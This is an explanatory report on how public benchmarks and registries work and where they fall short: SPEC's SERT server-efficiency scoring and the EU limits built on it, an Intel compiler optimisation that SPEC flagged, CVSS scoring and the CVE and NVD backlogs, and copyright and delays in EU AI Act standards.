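A few workstation makers founded SPEC in 1988. It now has more than 120 members, including hardware and software companies, universities and government agencies, according to a SPEC description quoted in a reader comment on Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

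SPEC developed SERT with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label for efficient products. SPEC (2013) released the first version in February 2013 as a mandatory test under the label's new server specification. That version scored each part of the server separately. SPEC (2017) added a single overall score and cut the running time from four hours to two. A regulator needs a single score to pass or fail a server, but someone has to decide how much each part counts toward it.

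### How a test run becomes a score

SERT runs eleven small programs, called worklets. Seven mainly test the processor, two the memory and two the storage. They do jobs such as compressing data, sorting numbers and reading files. SPEC's *The SERT 2 Metric and the Impact of Server Configuration* (2021) explains the calculation, which for most worklets goes like this:

1. The tool finds the highest rate at which the server can complete the worklet's transactions, such as compressing one block of data.
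2. It also runs the worklet at lower rates, usually 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the maximum for processor worklets, by pausing between transactions. A meter records the power at each level.
3. It divides the performance at each level by a fixed reference score for that worklet, which puts different jobs on a common scale, and then divides the result by the average power.
4. It combines the levels into a score for the worklet, the worklets into scores for processor, memory and storage, and those three into the final score.

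SPEC gives these results for an encryption worklet:

| Load level | Normalised performance | Power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49.6 | 177 W | 0.281 |
| 50% | 99.2 | 294 W | 0.337 |
| 75% | 148.8 | 408 W | 0.365 |
| 100% | 199.5 | 469 W | 0.425 |

At a quarter of its top speed, the server still used 38 per cent of its full power, which a test at full load would not have shown. SERT combines the results at the four levels by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, and multiplying it by 1,000, which gives about 348. With this kind of average, a 10 per cent improvement counts equally at every level. An ordinary average would give more weight to high loads, where servers are usually most efficient.

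The final score is also a geometric mean, but a weighted one:

Score = processor efficiency^0.65 × memory efficiency^0.30 × storage efficiency^0.05

SPEC's example server scores 85.75 for the processor, 36.50 for memory and 22.05 for storage, which gives an overall score of 62.01. Doubling the processor's efficiency would multiply the overall score by 2^0.65, an increase of 57 per cent. Doubling memory efficiency would add 23 per cent, and doubling storage efficiency about 4 per cent.

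The result also depends on which parts the tester installs. When SPEC replaced the example server's single hard disk with eight, the storage score rose to 124.64. The extra disks drew power during the other tests, which lowered the processor and memory scores, but the total still rose slightly, to 63.00. Memory matters more, and adding a second module to a slower server raised its score by 29 per cent because the processor had been waiting for data.

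The EU limits which server configurations manufacturers can use for testing. A manufacturer can test a family of similar servers through its weakest and strongest configurations, but under European Commission (2020) guidance, each of those must contain exactly two storage drives. Every memory channel, the path between the processor and memory modules, must also be full.

### Who chose the weights

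SPEC says that "expert groups" decided the weights and that the weights reflect real workloads. Much of the expertise came from industry. DIGITALEUROPE (2016), a trade association for technology companies, worked with SPEC's power committee and a working group of The Green Grid, an industry consortium, to develop its position on a single score. The three groups compared possible formulas using SERT results from ENERGY STAR-labelled servers and from SPEC's own tests.

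*Analysis of the Server Efficiency Rating Tool*, a separate Green Grid study by Dietrich, Neelakantachar and colleagues, used manufacturers' data to assess SERT and consider how regulators could use it to set limits. Everyone credited on the study worked, or had worked, for IBM, AMD, Dell or Intel.

The weights can change which server scores highest. SPEC tested its example server with three processor models. The 18-core version scored 62.01, the 10-core version 59.30 and the 6-core version 39.99, although the 10-core version had the best memory score. If memory counted for 55 per cent and the processor for 40, the 10-core version would score about 2 per cent higher than the 18-core one. The official weights are a judgment about what servers are for, and companies that sell large processors helped to make it. The weights may still be sensible, since the processor usually does most of a server's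 work and the processor worklets also use memory.

The manufacturers' knowledge improved the test. For instance, SPEC's engineers found that leaving memory channels empty can slow a processor with many cores by almost 40 per cent. An outside designer might have missed this and blamed the processor for the poor performance of a badly assembled server. Manufacturers also watch one another, so AMD would probably have objected to a formula that clearly favoured Intel.

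Rivalry between companies gives less protection when they want the same thing. They all benefit from limits their existing products can meet, and none has much reason to insist on testing a power-hungry component they all sell. Regulators therefore need independent evidence most when they set the pass mark and decide what the test will cover.

### What each rule fixes

Version 3.0 of the ENERGY STAR server specification required version 2.0.1 of SERT, according to *U.S. EPA adopts SPEC SERT 2.0.1 to measure active state efficiency* (2018). The EU put the formula into law. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* (2019) lists the eleven worklets and the three weights but doesn't name SERT. Manufacturers may use officially recognised European standards or other reliable, reproducible methods. The link to SERT is a European standard, EN 303 470, whose metric uses the tool,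 according to iTeh Standards' *Energy Efficiency measurement methodology and metrics for servers*.

Under the EU's approach, SPEC can't change the legal weights by releasing new software. However, the regulation doesn't list the reference scores that SERT uses to normalise performance. If a new version of SERT halved them all, every server's efficiency would appear to double, and a server that scored 5 would pass a limit of 9.5. This is unlikely, because SPEC says its calculation method will stay the same even if regulators change their limits, but the regulation's text doesn't prevent it.

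SPEC also has to keep SERT working with new products. In June 2017 it announced that SERT would not support Windows Server 2016 until a fix for a memory problem was available. The next month it added support for new families of Intel and AMD server processors. According to *SPEC Updates SERT Suite for ISO-Compliant Server Energy Efficiency Benchmarking* (Ganesh, 2021), SPEC later issued version 2.0.4 so that an international measurement standard could incorporate SERT.

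EU manufacturers and importers generally assess their own servers. National authorities can then test a single unit and accept it if its efficiency is no more than 10 per cent below the declared figure. If it fails, they normally test three more and use the average. This is a stronger check than reading a vendor's documents because the authority gets its own measurement.

The EU requires manufacturers to publish each server's efficiency on a free website, but SPEC's fair-use rules forbid anyone who runs SERT 2 for research outside a regulatory programme from comparing the results with official ones. SPEC's licence also bans using SERT figures to promote one product over another. That ban may prevent misleading claims, but the research restriction makes it harder for an outsider to publish evidence that an official figure is wrong.

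### Limits from 2019

The EU minimums took effect in March 2020 and apply to servers with one or two processor sockets. The Commission also published the scores of the best products on the market in April 2019:

| Type of server | Minimum score | A top score in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One socket | 9.0 | 17.7 |
| Two sockets | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| Blade or multi-node (several servers in one enclosure) | 8.0 | 47.3 |

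These scores appear to be on a different scale from SPEC's example. Otherwise the older server in that example, which scored 62.01, would be more than twice as efficient as the best two-socket rack server of 2019.

The best servers therefore scored between about two and six times the minimum before the rule applied. Some gap is normal, because a legal minimum is meant to remove the worst products. The Commission consulted manufacturers and other interested parties in a preparatory study, and it expected modest results. It estimated that all its server requirements together would directly save 2.4 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 5 per cent of the 48 terawatt-hours that servers would use that year.

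A fixed limit also gets easier to meet as hardware improves. If efficiency rose by 15 per cent a year, the successor to a design that scored exactly 9.5 in 2020 would score about 22 in 2026. The actual rate may differ, but at almost any plausible rate the limit would now exclude very few new designs. The excluded designs would most likely be low-end configurations, since SPEC's example server lost over a third of its score when fitted with a small, slow processor.

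The Commission was supposed to review the regulation by March 2022. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424*, a page by the appliance-efficiency non-profit CLASP, gives 2023 as the expected date of a revision. In September 2026, however, *Servers and data storage products*, a page by the Slovenian chamber of commerce (GZS), still described the regulation as under review. The 2019 regulation remained in force, with some amendments the Commission had made in 2021.

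The test also omits graphics processors and other accelerators, which do much of the computing in AI data centres. SPEC advises testers to remove them because SERT would count their power use but not their output. The EU likewise requires testers to remove accelerator cards before measuring efficiency. It exempts high-performance computing servers, including some machines designed for deep learning, and servers with built-in accelerators. A server with many graphics cards can therefore pass based on the efficiency of its ordinary processor, however much electricity the cards use.

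### An Intel compiler and one test in ten

A company can improve its score on another SPEC benchmark, SPEC CPU 2017, without improving much else. The benchmark measures how fast a computer runs a set of real programs. SPEC supplies the source code, and the tester chooses a compiler, the software that turns the code into instructions for the processor. A better compiler can legitimately make programs faster.

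In February 2024 SPEC added a note to results that used certain versions of an Intel compiler. It had ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of the code and data in one benchmark, a program that converts XML documents into other formats, to make a change with "narrow applicability". ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) quotes the note in full. Tom's Hardware puts the number of affected results at more than 2,600, mostly for servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors.

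Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the change could raise the overall score for integer programs by 9 per cent. That score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so one test alone would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise it by that much (1.09^10 = 2.37). A buyer whose programs did different work from that test would have seen little or no improvement.

SPEC doesn't explain in its note how it discovered the tuning, but the published results contain a clue, which ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* points out. A server with newer, slightly faster Intel processors and a later compiler beat an older server on nine of the ten tests, but it was clearly slower on the XML test, although the processor cores were almost the same. Anyone could make this comparison because SPEC publishes each test's result and the compiler version.

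SPEC left the results in its database "for historical reference" and said it would publish no more that used the optimisation, though some news reports, such as TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, said it had invalidated them. By then Intel had removed the optimisation from newer compilers, so the ruling came too late to affect many purchases. One reader of ServeTheHome suggested that the optimisation could have arisen innocently, because developers test each new compiler on the same programs and gradually tune it to them. SPEC's finding that the compiler relied on knowledge of the benchmark's data makes that harder to believe, though it doesn't establish anyone's intentions.

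SPEC released a successor, SPEC CPU 2026, in May 2026, with 52 benchmarks instead of 43 (SPEC, 2026). Its rules ban optimisations that recognise a benchmark by name or depend on information available only from the benchmark. An optimisation is normally acceptable if it speeds up part of at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75 per cent, based on the median of ten runs with and without it. If these two tests conflict or don't settle the matter, SPEC applies broader criteria that require judgment. SPEC reviews results before publishing them on its site, but it employs no independent auditor and its rules assume that testers are honest.

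The 2024 ruling didn't affect compliance with either energy programme, because both use SERT. But similar tuning could also inflate SERT scores. If it made one of the seven processor worklets 2.4 times as efficient, the overall score would rise by about 8 per cent (2.4^(0.65/7) = 1.085), enough to lift a two-socket server from 8.8 to the EU minimum of 9.5. An authority that retested the server with the same software would get the same inflated score, just as an AI model that had memorised a test's answers would score well on every retest.

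The EU bans products that detect a test and change their performance to get a better result. The ban might not cover software that speeds up a particular pattern of code wherever it appears, because that may not count as detecting a test. Replacing the test programs would be more dependable, because tuning for the old ones would then give little advantage. But the EU regulation names each of SERT's eleven test programs, called worklets, so SPEC could not replace one for EU purposes until the Commission amended the regulation.

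## The public list of software vulnerabilities and its contractor

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take control of a computer. Security staff around the world identify known flaws by their numbers on a public list, which a contractor runs for the US government. The list needs new entries every day, unlike a server benchmark, which can stay usable for years without changes. In 2024 the government fell badly behind in analysing new entries, and in 2025 the contract to run the list came within hours of expiring.

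The list is called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE, a non-profit company, runs it under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. Each flaw gets an identifier such as CVE-2026-1731. As CERT-EU's *CVE* explains, MITRE relies on a network of "numbering authorities" to allocate these identifiers. Many of these authorities are software companies that number the flaws in their own products.

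Most organisations rate how serious a flaw is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, owns CVSS, publishes the whole method and lets anyone use it for free.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The database takes in every CVE entry, and NIST "enriches" it with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Many companies use software that compares those product lists with their installed programs. If NIST hasn't yet added the products for a new flaw, the software may not flag it, even if it has been on the public list for weeks.

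### From a score to a deadline

In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Seven of the answers have fixed numerical values, and these are the highest:

| Question | Worst answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Not very | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 |
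| Must a user do something, such as open a file? | No | 0.85 |
| How much secret data can leak? | All of it | 0.56 |
| How much data can the attacker alter? | All of it | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker shut the system down? | Completely | 0.56 |

The eighth question concerns "scope", which is unchanged if the damage stays within the part of the system responsible for the flaw. In that case the calculation is

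Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS always rounds up, giving 9.8. Scores from 9.0 are "critical" and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high".

Suppose a second analyst decides that the attacker would first need an ordinary user account. The third value falls from 0.85 to 0.62, exploitability falls to 2.84, and the score becomes 8.8, which lowers the rating from critical to high. CISA's 2019 order to federal agencies, *BOD 19-02*, gave them 15 days to fix a critical flaw on a system connected to the internet and 30 days to fix a high one, so the second analyst's answer doubled the time allowed.

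### Agreement between analysts, and prediction of attacks

Analysts often disagree about how to score a flaw. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey of 59 people, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings to the same flaws. The published formula always produces the same score from the same answers, but scores can still differ because people choose the answers.

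The scores are also a weak guide to which flaws attackers will use. FIRST tested this with data from October 2023 while describing a separate system it runs for predicting attacks. Patching every flaw that scored 7 or more would have meant fixing 57 per cent of all scored flaws. That would have covered 82 per cent of the flaws attackers went on to try, but only 4 per cent of the flaws fixed would have been ones attackers tried. The score is still somewhat informative, as those figures imply that a flaw at or above 7 was about three times as likely to attract an attack as one below it. FIRST's guidance warns users that the basic score measures severity and not risk, but CISA's 2019 deadlines treated it as a measure of both.

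Attackers use few of the vulnerabilities that are disclosed. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw attackers use only 0.23 per cent of those disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Some attacks go unseen, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to justify treating every severe flaw as an emergency. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* quotes Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, as saying that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored".

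### The current federal rule

CISA has gradually moved its rules away from severity scores. In 2021 it started a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities and ordered agencies to fix the flaws in it. On 10 June 2026 it combined that order and the 2019 one in a new directive, which, as CISA (2026) explains, lets agencies put off lower-risk repairs. Four questions now set the deadline, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026):

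1. Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system?
2. Is the flaw's CVE number in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, and some minor flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies must apply these deadlines from 7 December 2026. Cloud companies that serve the government must follow matching rules from the same day, and those that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies them, had planned to give them until January 2028 (FedRAMP, 2026).

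None of the four questions depends on a CVSS score, so disagreements between analysts now have little effect on CISA's deadlines. But the new directive relies on CVE numbers at least as heavily as the old ones did. CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for each CVE number, and it adds a flaw to the catalogue only if the flaw has a number, as @IT's *「非公開APIだから安全」はもう通用しない AIが変える脆弱性発見の常識* (2026) points out. If the numbering stopped, CISA would have no ordinary way to list a new flaw, even if attackers were already using it.

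### The backlog at NIST

In February 2024 NIST suddenly slowed its analysis of new entries. Over the next three months, it did not analyze 11,885 of the 12,720 vulnerabilities added to the database, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and so benefits when the free database falls behind. NIST blamed the growing number of vulnerabilities and "a change in interagency support", meaning help from other parts of the government. It hired a contractor that spring and expected to catch up by the end of September 2024.

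NIST never cleared the backlog. It analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 and were still rising. On 15 April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every entry (NIST, 2026). It now concentrates on flaws that could do widespread damage, such as those in software it classes as critical. It lists the rest as "lowest priority" and analyses them if someone asks by email and staff have time. It also moved every unanalysed entry from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category, which took the backlog out of the queue but left those entries without the missing data.

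The harm to federal agencies was probably limited, because NIST had always prioritised the flaws in CISA's catalogue and left none of them in the backlog. CISA also began adding its own analysis to CVE records in May 2024, under a programme described in its *Unlocking Vulnrichment*. The gap matters more to organisations that want to fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and to small organisations that can't afford a commercial database.

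NIST has struggled to meet even the narrower goal. In the first two months of the new policy, 13,441 vulnerabilities were published, and NIST did not schedule 5,099 of them for analysis. *Two Months In* (2026) reports that NIST analysed 6,759 of the others, so by mid-June it had analysed about half of the new entries. Its pace was about 109 a day, slightly below its 2025 average of 115, although the 109 excludes any work on older entries.

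NIST has also stopped routinely scoring flaws that already have a score from the numbering authority. This saves work but removes a second opinion. The remaining score often comes from the company that made the faulty product, which may prefer a lower one. That company can score its own flaw, whereas a bond issuer that wants a better rating has to find an agency willing to give it.

### AI-found flaws, and invented ones

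The number of new entries grew much faster in 2026. The database published about 29,000 CVE entries in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025, and had already published 85,000 in 2026 when they were counted in October. The latest pace is about 590 a day, according to @IT. At its 2025 rate, NIST could analyse a fifth of those. In September, CVEForecast.org projected about 96,000 entries for the whole year, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). At the October pace, the total would be well above that.

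AI systems that search code for flaws explain part of the increase, but nobody knows how much. CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found, and @IT cautions that changes in numbering and reporting also affect the totals. Among the flaws Google's researchers attributed to AI, half would let an attacker remotely run programs on the victim's computer, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The researchers think this mostly reflects where people choose to use the tools.

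Speed matters as well as volume. An AI research agent found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication. Five more groups followed within a week. Even an accurate product list is of little use against attacks like these if NIST adds it a month later.

AI also produces false entries. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single online code repository and concluded that an AI had invented 54 of them. Those 54 had still reached NIST's database, and one received a severity score of 10. The CVSS formula can't detect invented flaws, because a description of one supplies all the inputs the formula needs. Somebody has to test the software, which is slow, skilled work for which NIST is already short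 of staff.

The agencies have begun to respond. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* with proposals to rebuild the whole CVE system. In September, CISA published a plan that lists ways to measure the quality of the CVE programme, from the speed of its decisions to the range of organisations taking part. But the plan sets no targets or deadlines, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026). In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), experts also complained that CISA hadn't released baseline figures. Without them, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the data improve.

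### The contract that nearly ran out

On Tuesday 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its funding would end the next day. Board members had no earlier notice, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the MITRE CVE Program Expiration and Renewal*, and the warning soon spread on social media. CISA extended the contract that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports. To do so, it only had to use an option already in the $57.8 million contract to continue until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA later said the problem had been contract administration, not money.

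That explanation is only partly reassuring, because it means an administrative delay could have interrupted a service used worldwide. People can check an open measure, but its survival still depends on who pays for its upkeep and whether anyone else could take over. Anyone could already download the entire CVE list and calculate a CVSS score by hand, but neither would have produced the next day's entries. By contrast, outsiders can't inspect Florida's private hurricane models, but several vendors earn fees from insurers, and if one closed, the state could still use the others.

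Public ownership doesn't guarantee reliability either. NIST runs its database itself and still fell behind for two years when its workload grew and outside support changed. The federal centre for testing AI models is part of NIST and faces the same risk.

Taking over from MITRE would be harder than copying its files. CVE numbers are useful because everybody uses the same ones. If two bodies numbered flaws separately, one flaw could have two names, and a company would need a reliable way to match them before it knew what to fix. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep issuing them in an emergency. That would have helped for a while, but it would not have decided who settles disputes, removes duplicates or admits new numbering authorities. These shared arrangements create lock-in, much as shared records kept mortgage lenders on an old credit score, although the CVE list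 is free.

### A safer budget and a secret contract

The near-lapse prompted alternatives within days. Members of the CVE board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to reduce the programme's dependence on a single government, according to eSecurity Planet. Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering system, as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European vulnerability database the next month. A 2022 EU directive had already required the database, though commentators sometimes present it as a reaction to the near-lapse. ENISA still takes part in the CVE programme.

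CISA and MITRE have since agreed a new contract. In January 2026 the board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member who helped found the CVE Foundation, understands that the programme used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget and now has protected funding. The foundation is reconsidering its plans as a result.

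Hardly anyone can confirm how safe the programme now is, because the contract is secret. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see it, citing legal protections, and a Freedom of Information Act request has gone unanswered. The 24-member board mostly gives advice, while MITRE makes the final decisions about operations. Although the public can inspect every entry in the list, it can't find out when the contract ends, what it costs or what standard of work it requires. A regulator relying on the list would need these details to plan for the next interruption.

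*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that supporters hoped to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. That could make the programme harder to drop by accident, but it would leave one government paying for it. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that critics were still calling the arrangement a "single point of failure" in November. Some Europeans would prefer their rules not to depend on it at all. CSO Online reports early discussions about using ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE numbers in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A company selling in both markets would then have to track two sets of numbers, but Europe would have a working substitute if the American contract lapsed.

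## Copyrighted technical standards and the EU AI Act

Unlike the free CVE list, technical standards with legal force often cost money. The private bodies that write them own the copyright and sell copies, so a builder or manufacturer may have to pay to find out what the law requires. American courts have mostly let outsiders post such standards online, and in 2024 the EU's highest court gave the public a way to obtain some of them. Since then, private bodies have been late in writing the standards that explain how companies can comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

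### Two American cases

Peter Veeck bought a copy of a model building code for $72 and posted it on his website about north Texas as the law of Anna and Savoy, two small towns that had adopted it. The Southern Building Code Congress International, the non-profit organisation that wrote and sold the code, accused him of infringing its copyright. In 2002 the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled for Veeck by nine votes to six, in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International*.

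The majority reasoned that nobody can own the law. It added that copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself or facts, and that once a town enacts a code, the only accurate way to state the town's law is to quote it. The organisation kept its copyright in the model code as a model. The judges limited the ruling to codes written for governments to enact. They distinguished earlier cases about a guide to used-car values and a set of medical billing codes, because governments had told people to use those works without enacting their text.

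That left some doubt about standards that federal agencies incorporate by reference. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group, had posted hundreds of these online, and ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013. In September 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the group without deciding whether a standard loses its copyright when an agency incorporates it. The court relied on fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission, and weighed the usual four factors:

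1. **Purpose.** Public.Resource.Org charged nothing and posted the standards to show people the law. The standards bodies had written them to record good industry practice, which is a different purpose.
2. **Type of work.** Standards are largely factual, and these ones had legal force, so copyright protected them only weakly.
3. **Amount copied.** The group copied whole documents, but agencies had incorporated whole documents.
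4. **Effect on sales.** The judges found this unclear. Free copies might replace paid ones, but after 15 years of posting the standards bodies had no economic analysis showing harm, and ASTM's sales had grown.

By then the dispute covered 217 standards. The lower court had let Public.Resource.Org post 184 of them in full and part of one more, but not the other 32, which differed in substance from the texts that agencies had incorporated. Incorporation covers only a fixed edition, and rulemaking is slow, so the free copy is often out of date. Customers who want current practice still have to buy the new edition, which protects some of the standards bodies' income.

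Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the staff who run committees and publish revisions, and that if sales fell they would have to charge members more or depend more heavily on the industries they write for. *Nonprofit Copying and Publication of Laws “Incorporated By Reference” is Fair Use* (Gesmer and Updegrove, 2023) explains that the private sector develops most American standards, so if standards disappeared, the government would have to replace many of them. The *Veeck* majority doubted that many would disappear, because it thought industries had strong reasons to write codes anyway, including consistent products and a chance to shape their own regulation.

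The evidence so far supports the courts, but it comes from one non-profit website. *Copyright case* (Hersh, 2023) notes that the 2023 ruling covers posting "at least when done for non-profit purposes". A company with a well-designed free site could take more customers from the standards bodies. But in October 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, a for-profit company, to take down ASTM standards while a lawsuit continued, because the company's fair use defence seemed likely to succeed. ASTM appealed. Standards bodies have backed a bill in Congress that would preserve their copyright in standards incorporated into law if they let people read them online for free. In July 2024 the bill narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives.

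### How European standards get legal effect

Since 1985 many EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements", such as that a toy must be safe, and left the technical details to "harmonised standards". Three recognised private bodies write these. The two that matter for AI are CEN, which covers most subjects, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. The European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

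1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. Commission officials may attend as observers but have no vote and don't write the text.
3. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment in a public enquiry, normally followed by a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
5. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's register of laws. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it has complied with the requirements the standard covers.
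6. The European Parliament or a member state can object later, and the Commission can then restrict the reference or withdraw it.

Companies may comply without following a harmonised standard, but then they have to prove that their own method meets the legal requirement. For example, the AI Act requires a company whose software ranks job applicants to have a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The company can follow a recognised standard by working through a list of requirements and keeping records. Otherwise, its lawyers and engineers have to interpret the Act's general wording themselves, and an inspector may disagree with them.

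Some companies also need the standards to avoid an outside assessment. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

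### The right to read a European standard

In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over crushed stone used in a Dublin youth centre, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In 2022 it upheld a rule that required cigarette makers to measure tar and nicotine by methods from ISO, the international standards body. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation had objected that the method understated what smokers inhale, because their fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that a testing machine leaves open. The court held that the ISO methods could bind companies with access to them, but not the general public, because the EU hadn't published them in the *Official Journal*.

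Public.Resource.Org then won a broader right of access. In 2018, it and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and finding no overriding public interest in disclosure, and a lower EU court agreed (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice reversed that decision in case C-588/21 P. It held that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, so the principles of openness and the rule of law justified releasing them (CJEU, *Public.Resource.Org*, 2024).

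The court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright, as Standards Norway's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* points out on behalf of the standards bodies. Nor did it order the EU to publish the full texts in the *Official Journal*. A reader can ask the Commission for a copy, which it normally has 15 working days to provide or refuse, but may not be free to repost it. The European ruling therefore goes further than the American one by requiring a public authority to hand over the text, but it lets the recipient do less with it.

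Both sides have since tried to settle what the ruling left open. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sued the Commission over the release of European standards based on their texts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, argued that if standards are law, the public should also be able to see who writes them, and in 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman about the committee writing the AI standards.

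### The committee for AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up that committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021, three years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The committee covers standards for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), large and small companies, universities and non-profit groups take part, the widest participation so far in European work on AI standards.

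Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate. Both descriptions could be accurate, because large companies can pay several experts to attend meetings for years, while a consumer group may have one. National standards bodies, not companies, vote on a finished draft, but by then the experts have made most of the technical choices.

The balance is difficult to check. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that the department responsible had no documents showing them. The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation, but its officials can't easily verify those reports without the affiliations. Even when a consultant's employer is known, the client paying for the work may not be. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients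 and the committee to publish its minutes.

The Commission says standardisation is "a private, independently operating activity" and that it cannot dictate technical content, but it follows the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to an article on the AI Standards Hub, until the first drafts went out for public comment, anyone else who wanted to follow progress needed insider access or had to piece together fragments of minutes and work programmes.

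### The missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and asked for the standards by April 2025. They were to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. JTC 21 missed the deadline. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request to match the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Most high-risk duties were due to begin that same month, so companies would have had no time to prepare even if JTC 21 had delivered the standards on time.

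In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for agreement among a very large group. JTC 21 also couldn't simply adopt international standards, because existing international work didn't cover some of the AI Act's requirements. An ordinary management-system standard can require a company to identify its own risks, but one written for the AI Act also has to reflect legal duties to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Experts may agree on how to measure an error rate but disagree about how much error is tolerable in software that screens job applicants.

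In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, aiming to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft then passed the public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote, and the committee would wait until the next edition to deal with comments from the enquiry.

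This shortcut saves time at the stage where outsiders have the most influence. If a hospital or trade union found a serious flaw during the enquiry, companies could still use the flawed text to show compliance until the Commission recognised a second edition. The law firm CMS reports that members of JTC 21 warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The Commission could refuse to recognise a bad standard, but after so much delay it would be under pressure to accept one.

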